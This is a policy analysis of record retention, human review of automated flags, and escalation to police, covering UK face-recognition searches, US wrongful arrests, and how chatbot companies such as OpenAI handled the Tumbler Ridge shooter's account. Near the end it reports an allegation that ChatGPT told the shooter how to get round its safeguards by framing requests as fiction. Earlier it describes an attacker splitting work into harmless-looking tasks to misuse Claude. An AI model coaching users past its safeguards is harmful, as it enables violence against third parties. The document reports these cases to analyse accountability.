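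Police delete DNA and fingerprints automatically, but not custody photographs. A UK Parliament committee report explains that the local computer systems holding the photographs have no link to the courts or prosecutors. These systems generally can't distinguish convicted people from unconvicted people or remove old pictures, so staff must find and delete each one by hand. At 11 of 17 forces inspected over two years, staff did this only when somebody asked, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they're cleared*. Yet Police Scotland voluntarily applies the same retention policy to photographs as to DNA and fingerprints, according to HMICS, Scotland's police inspectorate. The practice in England and Wales seems to result more from old software and low priority than from a considered view that the photographs are needed.

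Police and the Home Office began a national programme in October 2023 to make retention more consistent. Bot Mutiny reports that the November 2026 inspection still found custody photographs that forces should have deleted, but does not give the number.

Deleting these photographs would barely improve the overall accuracy of searches. Deleting a million of the roughly 19 million pictures would make wrong candidates only about 5% rarer. But the people in those million pictures would no longer be at risk of turning up as wrong candidates, a benefit that average accuracy figures barely reflect.

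The police have a reasonable argument for keeping photographs of people who were not convicted. Some of these people later commit a crime, and an old photograph may be the only way to identify them. The Metropolitan Police has also begun running face searches on unsolved cases from years ago. A force could measure how useful these photographs are by counting the confirmed identifications that came from them. But when Wilding and Milmo asked the Metropolitan Police how many arrests its face searches had led to, it said it did not have the data.

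A police force can easily keep a cleared man's photograph for ten years and have no record of who searched it last week. CaraComp writes that the inspectors found police were not always logging their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the data protection regulator's audits of five forces in August 2026 had also found problems with both record-keeping and retention. Forces needed clearer records of what personal information they used and whom they shared it with, and they had to make sure they did not keep the pictures they searched with for longer than necessary.

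The promised statute on police biometrics could require automatic deletion and proper logs, but ministers had not put the bill before Parliament by 17 November 2026. On that date, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner complained in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that the plans lacked detail in several important areas.

### What live cameras delete

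Police are much stricter about keeping records from live face recognition. The system deletes unmatched faces at once, so the pool of stored faces does not grow as people walk past. But if officers wrongly arrest a man at the same camera and photograph him in custody, the photograph may stay in the national database for years.

Immediate deletion makes errors harder to study. If a wanted person passes without an alert, no facial data remains to show the miss. The National Physical Laboratory could compare several thresholds on the same crowd in 2022 only because it had recorded the video. A force that holds camera footage for up to 31 days could in principle do something similar in that time, although it would need a good legal reason to scan everyone again. Using volunteers is better because they can agree to let the police keep their pictures for as long as the test requires.

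British Transport Police's rule of deleting the facial data behind an alert within 24 hours could cause more trouble. If a man complains three days after a wrongful stop, the footage should still exist, but the data that produced the match may be gone. The force could avoid this by telling everyone it stops about the deadline, or by keeping the data from false alerts for a few weeks. There are so few false alerts that keeping the data would do little harm to privacy, and the force could let each person choose whether theirs is kept.

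Keeping counts doesn't require keeping anyone's facial data. Outsiders can use the Metropolitan Police's published figures to check the error rate of each deployment long after the facial data have been deleted. But they can't check whether errors fall unequally on different groups, because the figures don't show how many people from each group walked past. An observer with a clicker, or a small sample of footage, could provide that information.

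### Chat records and slow misuse

The conflict is sharper for a company that runs an AI chatbot. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and unreleased products, so the company has a strong reason to delete what they write. But it may need old conversations to notice that somebody is using the chatbot to prepare a crime.

Three large developers had quite different terms for consumers at the end of 2025:

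| Service | Ordinary conversations | Conversations kept for longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Where law or security requires it |
| Anthropic's Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged for misuse, and up to 7 years for the scores behind the flag |
| Google's Gemini | 18 months by default, or a period the user chooses; up to 72 hours with the history switched off | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen them, even if the user deletes the original |

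The main differences are in the last column. A Claude user who deletes a conversation can expect it to disappear within a month unless the company's software has flagged it, which the user may not know. With Gemini, whether a deleted conversation disappears depends on whether a reviewer happened to pick it. Developers often keep business customers' records for shorter periods, and some customers arrange for the developer to keep nothing. The developer can then still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but it can't review earlier ones.

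Older records are useful because a careful attacker can split a project into pieces that each seem harmless. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, breaking the work into small technical tasks and pretending to be testing its targets' defences. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation after detecting it, so a month of records may well have been enough, though it would not be enough against an attacker who spread the work over a longer period.

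Suppose investigators notice an account once it has made five suspicious requests within the period they can see. An attacker who makes one every ten days never has more than four in a 30-day record, but reaches five well within a 90-day one. Keeping records longer also flags more innocent users, who sometimes make requests that look suspicious. Suppose an ordinary user makes one by chance every 300 days on average. If these requests are independent, fewer than one innocent user in ten million will make at least five in a given 30 days. That rises to about 16 in a million over 90 days and about 8 in 1,000 over a year. A service with 100 million users would therefore flag around 800,000 innocent people if it kept records for a year.

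A developer that keeps conversations for longer has to require a stronger pattern before it acts, or its investigators will have too many false positives to review. Longer retention also doesn't help catch an attacker who opens a new account every month. To do that, the developer would have to link accounts through payment details or devices, which requires holding even more personal information.

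Anthropic's longer retention period for scores suggests a compromise in which a company deletes the text of a conversation and keeps only a score for how suspicious it was. The score reveals far less about the user and still lets the company see a pattern build up over years. But nobody can check a score once the text is gone. If the classifier wrongly scored a novelist's questions about poison as a plot, that score could stay on her record for seven years, even though the text needed to show the mistake would be deleted after two.

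Companies can't always keep their promises to delete records, either. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT was reproducing its articles. The obligation lasted until late September. People who had deleted their conversations in April or May had no say, and such an order can cover any record that hasn't already been erased.

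### Setting a retention period

A deployer first needs to work out when a record stops improving the decision it was collected for. Suppose a recent default raises a borrower's chance of defaulting again from 5% to 25%, and the extra 20 percentage points halve every year. The chance is 15% after one year and 10% after two. A lender with a 10% threshold would then have no reason to refuse this borrower because of the old default, so the record would no longer improve its decision. A lender can estimate the real rate of decline from its own past loans.

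The next decision is who else can see the record, and how much of it. In Sweden, the flag for a default stayed equally prominent until it was removed, and employers could not tell how serious the default had been. An agency could have protected people's jobs without affecting lending by showing outsiders less than it showed banks, or by hiding the flag from them sooner.

The deployer also has to decide when the retention period starts. A record of a missed payment can last much longer if the deployer counts three years from the day the debtor pays rather than from the day the payment was missed. Similarly, a chatbot company can keep a conversation longer by counting from the last message instead of the first. If the period restarts whenever something new happens, the record of anyone who is often in contact with the organisation may never be deleted.

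How long a deployer should keep records depends on how long a mistake might take to come to light. If applicants have a year to challenge a refusal, a lender that deletes its record of the reasons after six months will be unable to explain its decision to anyone who complains later. The deployer should keep the evidence for at least as long as people can appeal, and pause deletion when someone appeals.

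An organization can keep old records as evidence without letting staff and software use them for new decisions. Old records mostly do harm when somebody uses them to refuse a loan or runs a search against them. A police force could remove a cleared person's photograph from the searchable database on the day the case ends, and keep a sealed copy until the time for complaints has passed. Sealed records can still leak, and courts can still demand them, so the need for evidence justifies delaying deletion by months rather than years.

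Finally, someone has to make sure the records are deleted. Experience with custody photographs suggests that a right to request deletion achieves very little when few people know about it and staff must delete records by hand. Automatic deletion is much more reliable, provided the software receives data showing that a case has closed or a debtor has paid. A deployer can check that deletion is working with little effort by searching every few months for a sample of records that should have been deleted.

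## Checking a flag before acting on it

Thresholds, lists and retention rules determine which people a system flags. The deployer must also decide whether a person checks each flag before anyone acts on it, what that person sees, and what happens when they disagree with a flag. Organisations often cite this check when critics complain about a model's errors. In its *Summary* of the face-search tests, the Home Office said police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from the algorithm's bias. If that is right, a biased model does little harm, and the threshold matters less too.

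### When a second look helps

A reviewer can correct a model's mistake only by noticing something the model missed. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant because she missed three payments. A loan officer who rings her and learns that she was in hospital that spring has new information, but one who sees only the score and the same credit file can do little more than repeat the model's calculation, probably less consistently.

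Reviewers also need enough time to use what they know and enough authority to act on it. A reviewer who has to clear 100 flags an hour has 36 seconds for each. If rejecting a flag takes a manager's signature but accepting one takes a click, tired reviewers will accept flags they doubt.

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and authority helps little if they misjudge the same cases as the model. An officer who stops someone at a live camera can avoid this problem because the person is there to give a name or show a bank card. When police search a database with a CCTV still, the operator usually has only the same two pictures as the software.

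### Why a face search returns the hardest strangers

Suppose an operator can reject nine out of ten random strangers. If the software returned random strangers, the operator would wrongly accept 10 of every 100. But a search of about 19 million photographs returns the strangers who look most like the suspect. If the operator can reject only five out of ten of these look-alikes, he or she would wrongly accept 50 of every 100, with the same skill as before.

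A second operator may help less than expected. If the two operators make unrelated mistakes, 25 of the 100 look-alikes get past both, but if the same faces fool them both, 50 still do.

An operator who rejects half of the look-alikes is much less effective than a good threshold. On the National Physical Laboratory's test pictures, raising the Cognitec threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut wrong returns from 27 to 2 per 1,000 searches. The operator would cut the 27 only to about 14. If the operator rejects the same share of wrong candidates for every group, the ratio between the groups' error rates doesn't change.

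### Experiments on people who check face matches

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a real system for catching passport fraud. The software searches a large database of passport photographs for faces like the applicant's, and a person decides whether any of them belongs to the applicant. Student volunteers got more than 50% of the decisions wrong for adults and more than 60% for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than the students. Specialist facial examiners, who had far more training, did 20 percentage points better.

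That leaves the specialists with an error rate of around 30%. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), in a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Florida, gives the same figure for professional examiners in simulated searches but doesn't name a study. These errors include missing the right person as well as choosing a wrong one, so the figure doesn't mean that examiners wrongly match 30% of innocent candidates.

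Telling reviewers what the software decided can also influence them. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some also saw a label giving an earlier decision, supposedly made by a computer or another person, on whether the faces matched. The labels didn't change how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but a "match" label made them more likely to call a pair a match, whether or not it was one. It made no difference whether they thought the decision came from a computer or a person.

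People who check facial recognition software's decisions can miss even its obvious mistakes. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which people saw the decisions of a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. They did better with this help than without it, but worse than the system would have done alone. In some of the experiments, the system erred only on pairs of faces that people usually judged correctly by themselves. Participants often let these errors stand, and they also overruled many correct decisions.

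Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) report more encouraging evidence in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*. They found that averaging one forensic examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm they tested was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiner and the algorithm rated each pair of faces separately, so neither influenced the other, and the examiners had weeks to work on 20 pairs. The pairs also didn't come from a search of millions of faces. Police could quite easily keep the ratings separate, but they can't avoid the look-alikes that such a search turns up.

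### What inspectors and auditors found in UK forces

UK police rely on two human checks, one by the operator and one by the investigating officer. The investigating officer's check matters more because the officer can find out things that aren't in either picture. The police inspectorate reported weaknesses in both checks in November 2026.

Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found unsuitable search pictures and confusion over whether a result was only a lead. They also found that some investigators "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries" before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they acted inappropriately. Pete Fussey, the former reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's system, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny.

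The findings are hard to reconcile with the Home Office's confidence that procedures protect the public. But "some investigators" could mean a handful or a third of them, and Bot Mutiny's account doesn't include the number of innocent people police arrested or questioned. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on face recognition, said police remained committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' acknowledgement of its potential.

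Lack of staff is a weak excuse. About 216,000 police searches returned at least one candidate in the year to March 2026. If an operator spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 36,000 hours, or roughly 20 full-time jobs across the country. A second operator would double that. Following up a lead properly takes much longer, but only a small share of searches may need it. In Scotland, 4,006 searches produced only 81 positive matches or leads, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*.

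Audits by the data regulator, the ICO, found similar problems. In March 2026 it reported on Essex, which uses live cameras, and Leicestershire, where it examined searches of stored pictures. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) says that all forces should routinely test for bias, whether from the technology or from the make-up of a watchlist, and that staff training could be better. Essex had paused its live cameras before the audit because it had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias. It had only one known false alert, so that count alone would have given it little reason to pause.

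By August the regulator had audited five police forces. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that they complied better with data protection law when using live cameras than when searching stored pictures. This is worrying because a wrong match at a live camera usually comes to light within minutes, whereas one from a stored picture can lead to a warrant months later. According to Winson, the auditors also wanted forces to make sure staff understood their roles. Otherwise, an operator may pass on a doubtful match expecting the investigator to check it, while the investigator assumes the operator already has.

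### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill described the investigation in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (New York Times, 2020). A security contractor watched the shop's video and sent a copy to the police. Five months later, a state police examiner used a still from the video to search a database of 49 million photographs, and the results included Robert Williams's driving licence photograph. The report sent to Detroit stated in capital letters that it was neither a positive identification nor grounds for arrest.

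Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to the security contractor. She had seen the thief only on the video, and she picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face to show that he was a different man.

The detectives followed the warning by taking a further step after the search, but the line-up could hardly have corrected the error. According to the ACLU complaint, police choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble their suspect. If software picked the suspect for his resemblance to the offender, he will probably look more like the offender than anyone else in the line-up. A witness who remembers the offender's face well may then be especially likely to pick the wrong man.

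Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent suspect 10% of the time. If the chance of guilt was 50% beforehand, a pick raises it to 89%. But if the suspect looks so much like the culprit that the witness would pick him 60% of the time even if he were innocent, the same pick raises it only to 57%. A detective who treats both picks as equally strong evidence will badly overestimate the chance of guilt in the second case.

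Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city agreed to pay $300,000, according to Action News Jax, and to adopt new rules for its police. Police may no longer arrest someone on a face search alone, or on a search followed directly by a line-up. They may not hold the line-up unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit the cases since 2017 in which police had used a face search to get an arrest warrant.

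The rule on line-ups would have stopped Williams's arrest, since the police had nothing else connecting him to the shop. It would probably have helped others too. According to the ACLU complaint, there have been 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face searches. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrong person from a line-up. Three of the 15 were in Detroit, including Porcha Woodruff's in 2023, more than two years after Williams's case was first in the news.

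None of the Detroit arrests came after the settlement. That is only weakly encouraging, because wrongful arrests can take years to become public. The complaint includes one from June 2021 that reporters did not cover until April 2026.

### Three arrests in Jacksonville

In autumn 2026, the press reported several wrongful arrests around Jacksonville, Florida. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames officers who treated possible matches from a facial recognition search as grounds for arrest. The most detailed account comes from a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers. The court has not yet ruled on his allegations.

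In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed the restaurant's CCTV screen with a phone. In the photo, the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The manager told the investigating officer that the man was a regular customer.

A sergeant at a different force, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran the picture through a face search and reported a "93% match" to Dillon. A similarity score isn't the probability that the match is correct. According to the complaint, the sergeant didn't mention the other candidates, their scores or the quality of the picture. The investigating officer called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose.

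In January the police showed the restaurant manager six photographs. She had been busy that night and had not seen or heard everything the man did, but she was "100%" sure he was Dillon. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The same week, a search of number-plate cameras did not find either of Dillon's two vehicles in the county on the day of the crime or the days either side.

After six months with no recorded work on the case, the officer applied for a warrant. He told the judge about the 93% match and the manager's choice. He left out Dillon's denial, the number-plate search, the 300 miles between Dillon's home and the restaurant, and the manager's remark about a regular customer. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and kept him in jail overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

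Detroit's rule would have stopped this case before the line-up, because only the search connected Dillon to the restaurant. A supervisor could have stopped it later by asking how someone who lived 300 miles away could be a regular. The lack of number-plate records was weaker evidence, since Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car, but a judge should have known about it.

Jacksonville Beach had a written policy that results were "strictly investigative leads" and that officers must make their own identification. The policy did not define an identification, so an officer could have thought a line-up was enough. Before Dillon's arrest, Wessler (2024), an ACLU lawyer who worked on Williams's case, argued in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that officers who heed the warning and investigate further can make the error worse.

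The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida face database, blames the arresting force. It says its agreement with Jacksonville Beach requires officers to be trained before they use the system, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. But the investigating officer didn't use the system. A sergeant at another force emailed him about the result, so a rule that covers only users could easily have left him out. The training needs to reach everyone who acts on a result.

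The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office made the other two arrests itself. Atlanta Black Star reports that in April 2025 a man with a fake Georgia identity card sold a stolen car for $30,000 in a supermarket car park. After a face search and a line-up, police had Jalil Richardson arrested in Charlotte, North Carolina. He told Action News Jax that he spent 33 days in jail there and another 50 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the case. The car sale had a known date and place, so detectives could have checked where Richardson was that day before asking for a warrant.

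The third man, whom reporters call Nick, is a father of two. A deputy arrested him on charges of soliciting a child online after relying on face recognition instead of investigating fully, according to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026). *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that the mistake cost him $45,000 and that a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A rule requiring evidence other than a face match would have led the deputy to check the account and device that sent the messages. If those records didn't lead to Nick, the deputy should not have arrested him.

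The sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said that if anyone offered a face match as grounds for arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. His agency was involved in all three cases, so stating the principle clearly was not enough to make officers follow it.

### Screeners who narrowed a gap and judges who widened one

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide good evidence that human review can still be useful. When someone reports a child at risk, a tool uses public records to predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home, and gives the family a score from 1 to 20. A call screener sees the score and also knows what the caller said, which the tool does not use. The screener then recommends whether to investigate.

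*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton et al., 2022) analyses four years of these decisions and reports interviews with the staff. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of White children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. Staff said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for things the tool handled badly.

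A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because some of the children whose cases screeners closed may have needed help. Cheng and colleagues' results were more mixed on accuracy than on disparity. The comparison is also with a hypothetical county where screeners always follow the tool.

A technical fault provides stronger evidence that the screeners could recognise errors. For a time, the Allegheny tool showed them some miscalculated scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account, which presumably didn't fit the score.

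Bail judges in Kentucky could also override a score, with worse results. From 2011 the state required them to consider a defendant's risk score, and the default for low and moderate scores was release without cash bail. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, compared defendants with similar cases and the same moderate risk level. Judges were more likely to override the default and require cash bail when the defendant was Black. Judges in counties with larger White populations also changed their practice more in response to the law, which widened the racial gap across the state.

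Albright's comparison can't rule out that judges saw relevant differences missing from the records. But the Allegheny screeners could have seen such differences too, so a deployer shouldn't assume that overrides reduce bias just because a thoughtful person makes them. The deployer can find out by counting overrides by group and checking how the cases turned out.

### A review procedure that can be audited

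For a police face search, the experiments and the wrongful arrests support a procedure along these lines:

1. Someone outside the investigation checks the search picture and refuses it if the face is too blurred, dark or turned away.
2. An operator compares the picture with the candidates without seeing the scores, the ranking or the details of the case. "None of these" is a normal answer.
3. A second operator does the same without knowing the first one's answer. If they disagree, the search has produced no lead.
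4. The investigator looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face, and writes down whatever counts against the match as well as whatever supports it.
5. Nobody shows the candidate's photograph to a witness until the investigator has found independent evidence of a link to the crime.
6. A supervisor reads the whole file before anyone applies for a warrant. The application tells the judge about the search, the quality of the picture and the evidence against the match.

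The police will lose some true leads this way. If two operators disagree about a blurred picture of the right man, the investigation may stall. The police could relax the third step when they only plan to look at public records next, and require it before they contact or arrest anyone. A social media platform that removes millions of posts a day can't have two people review each one, but it could require two reviewers for account bans and have one person review the other removals, or only a sample of them.

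At each step, staff should record their answer, the time and the reason. An auditor can test the operators by planting searches in which every candidate is wrong, using volunteers' photographs like those in the laboratory's tests. If operators accept a candidate in 25 of 50 such searches, their true error rate is probably between about 36% and 64%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the check is weak. The auditor must remove the planted cases before they reach an investigator, and should include enough volunteers from each group to compare error rates.

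Planted errors are important because they help show whether a reviewer is checking the flags. This is hard to tell from the reviewer's rate of agreement with the software alone. If 99% of flags are right, a careful reviewer will accept about 99% of them, and one who accepts everything will accept only slightly more.

An auditor can find other signs in the records that a review has become a formality. Reviewers may spend the same few seconds on a dark, blurred picture as on a clear one, or paste the same reason into every file. They may never ask for more information, and supervisors may never send a case back. The auditor could also count how many warrant applications mention any evidence against the match. If none do, either every case was unusually strong or officers are leaving that evidence out, as Dillon says they did in his case.

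## Deciding when to escalate, notify and reverse

When a reviewer confirms a flag, someone has to decide whether to *escalate* the case, which means passing it to someone with more authority, inside or outside the organisation. A moderator at a chatbot company who reads what looks like a plan for a shooting can close the account, pass the case to a senior colleague or ask the company to call the police. Escalating too rarely may leave a dangerous person free to act, but escalating too readily sends the police after innocent people. The company must also decide what to tell the user, and what to do if the user disputes the decision.

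### The account OpenAI closed before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

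O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. The company's software detected the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but did not refer her because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

The Decoder, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, writes that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police. Some recommended it, but the company's leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web (2026).

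The question of who overruled OpenAI's investigators is now before the courts. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed on 2 September by people who were present at the school. The plaintiffs allege that the investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, and that the team responsible for public relations rejected the advice. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. He said that the investigators report to him and that the head of that team had no part in the original decision.

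If the plaintiffs are right, the wording of the referral rule mattered less than who had the final say. A company can guard against managers wrongly rejecting recommendations to call the police by recording each recommendation and, if it was rejected, who rejected it and why. An auditor could then check how often managers rejected these recommendations and whether their reasons concerned the risk of violence.

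The ban achieved little, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. Closing an account stops a person from using one product for a while, but it doesn't protect the people they may be planning to hurt, and the company may lose its only way to see what the person does next.

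### What OpenAI changed, and when

The current rule appears in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026. The table compares it with the rule OpenAI applied to Van Rootselaar's account.

| | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for telling the police | "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
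| Evidence | Signs of credible and imminent planning | The user need not mention a target, means or time |
| Van Rootselaar's first account | Banned but not referred | OpenAI says it would refer it |

The two tests are worded so similarly that anyone who compared only the published text could easily miss a change that, by OpenAI's account, would have reversed its decision. The main difference is in the evidence reviewers need, because someone may be planning an attack without telling a chatbot where, how and when. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases.

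OpenAI probably loosened its criteria before the shooting. O'Leary's letter, sent 16 days after the attack, says the company had worked with experts to refine them "several months ago". If the criteria were already as loose then as they were in late February, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had recently banned. Doing so would have led it to refer Van Rootselaar while she was still alive. In early March, Ottawa asked OpenAI for a review of this kind, covering a year of flagged messages. The Logic reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the minister the work was already under way.

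A deployer that loosens a referral rule should recheck its recent cases if it still has the records. Without that check, the new rule protects people only from users the software flags after the change.

After the shooting, OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence.

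### The critics and the inquiries

Canadian politicians thought this was too little. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, expressed disappointment after meeting OpenAI in February and said he expected firms to report credible warning signs quickly, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

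Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who make money from them. OpenAI's changes are voluntary, so it could tighten its criteria again next year without asking anyone. No Canadian law requires an AI company to report a threat it has identified, according to The Next Web.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That is possible, but far from certain. The call would have come about eight months before the attack. Officers would have needed legal grounds to act on a teenager's conversations with a chatbot, and the effect of whatever they did would have had to last until the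 attack in February.

The chief coroner's inquest may clarify what a call could have achieved. It will examine how online platforms share information with the police and how mental health services and public safety bodies work with the people who oversee firearms. But the coroner cannot make OpenAI take part, according to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*.

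British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also had trouble getting information from OpenAI. The commissioner asked the company about its practices in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Canada's AI safety institute, by contrast, had obtained OpenAI's protocols by April and was writing a report on them, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

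On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered most of Van Rootselaar's chat logs to be released on 8 December, but withheld those about weapons and explosives. Readers will then be better able to judge whether OpenAI misapplied its old rule or the rule was too strict.

The logs are also evidence of how the model behaved. Mother Jones magazine has reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fiction. If so, a better model would have helped her less, whatever the referral rule was, but it still would not have alerted anyone about her.

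### A father whom Google reported

Google made the opposite error in February 2021, as Kashmir Hill reported in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (New York Times, 2022). A San Francisco father, whom she calls Mark, photographed his son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

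Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to his Google account, where the company's software flagged them as possible child abuse. Two days after he took them, Google disabled the account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number. Google also reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation.

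Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. Meanwhile, a detective had obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including his searches, messages and location history, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The detective could not reach Mark because Google had cut off his email and phone. Mark found out from a letter that December. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused and later told him it would permanently delete the account.

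Google stood by its decision. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video, but thought it sounded like a private family moment.

Google's report to the authorities is easier to defend than its handling of the appeal. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, and a reviewer can't tell from a photograph that it was taken for a doctor. But the law did not require Google to close the account permanently. By the time of Mark's second appeal, a detective acting on Google's report had examined far more of his private life than Google's reviewers had and had cleared him. Google still kept the account closed.

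Mark had asked the detective to contact Google for him, and the detective said there was nothing he could do. A company that refers people to the police could fix this with fairly little effort by giving investigators a way to report the outcome and reopening a case whenever they find no crime.

### What a broad or a strict rule costs

Suppose a chatbot company flags 1,000 accounts for violent content and two of the users will go on to attack someone. It can choose between two rules for referring users to the police:

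| | Broad rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred | 400 | 20 |
| Future attackers referred | 2 | 1 |
| Future attackers missed | 0 | 1 |
| Other people referred | 398 | 19 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 0.5% | 5% |

Under the broad rule, the company refers one more attacker and 379 more people who would never have hurt anyone. But a referral doesn't always prevent an attack. If the police stop a quarter of the attackers they hear about, the broad rule produces about 1,500 extra wrong referrals for each additional attack prevented.

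Whether that is worth it depends on what the police do with a referral. If an officer spends a day on each, the 380 extra referrals take less than two years of one officer's time, which seems justified by a good chance of preventing a school shooting. If armed officers turn up at 1,500 homes, they may well hurt somebody. And if detectives read everything each person has written, as they did with Mark, those people lose a lot of privacy.

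A broad rule therefore makes most sense when the first response is mild, such as checking whether the person owns a gun or is already known to the police. The police could then reserve home visits and warrants for cases where they find something more. The company can also investigate the 400 accounts further before it refers anyone. OpenAI has a stage like this, in which staff assess a limited number of cases against structured criteria. This stage helps only if staff look at something new, such as the user's earlier conversations.

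Users may trust the chatbot more under the strict rule, and someone with violent thoughts may be easier to calm down if they are willing to talk about them. But besides missing an attacker, the rule has another drawback, which is that the company may not use that trust well. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases say that OpenAI's chatbot did the opposite.

A real company would struggle to fill in this table. Attacks are so rare that finding two among 1,000 accounts would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000. The evidence on the strict rule is even weaker, because a rule that catches nearly all attackers, or hardly any, might still catch one out of two.

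The company also seldom learns what its users do later. OpenAI linked Van Rootselaar to her second account because her name was in the news. If a banned user assaults a relative in another country, the company will probably never hear of it and will count its decision not to refer them to the police as correct. Referrals are hard to judge for a different reason. When the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

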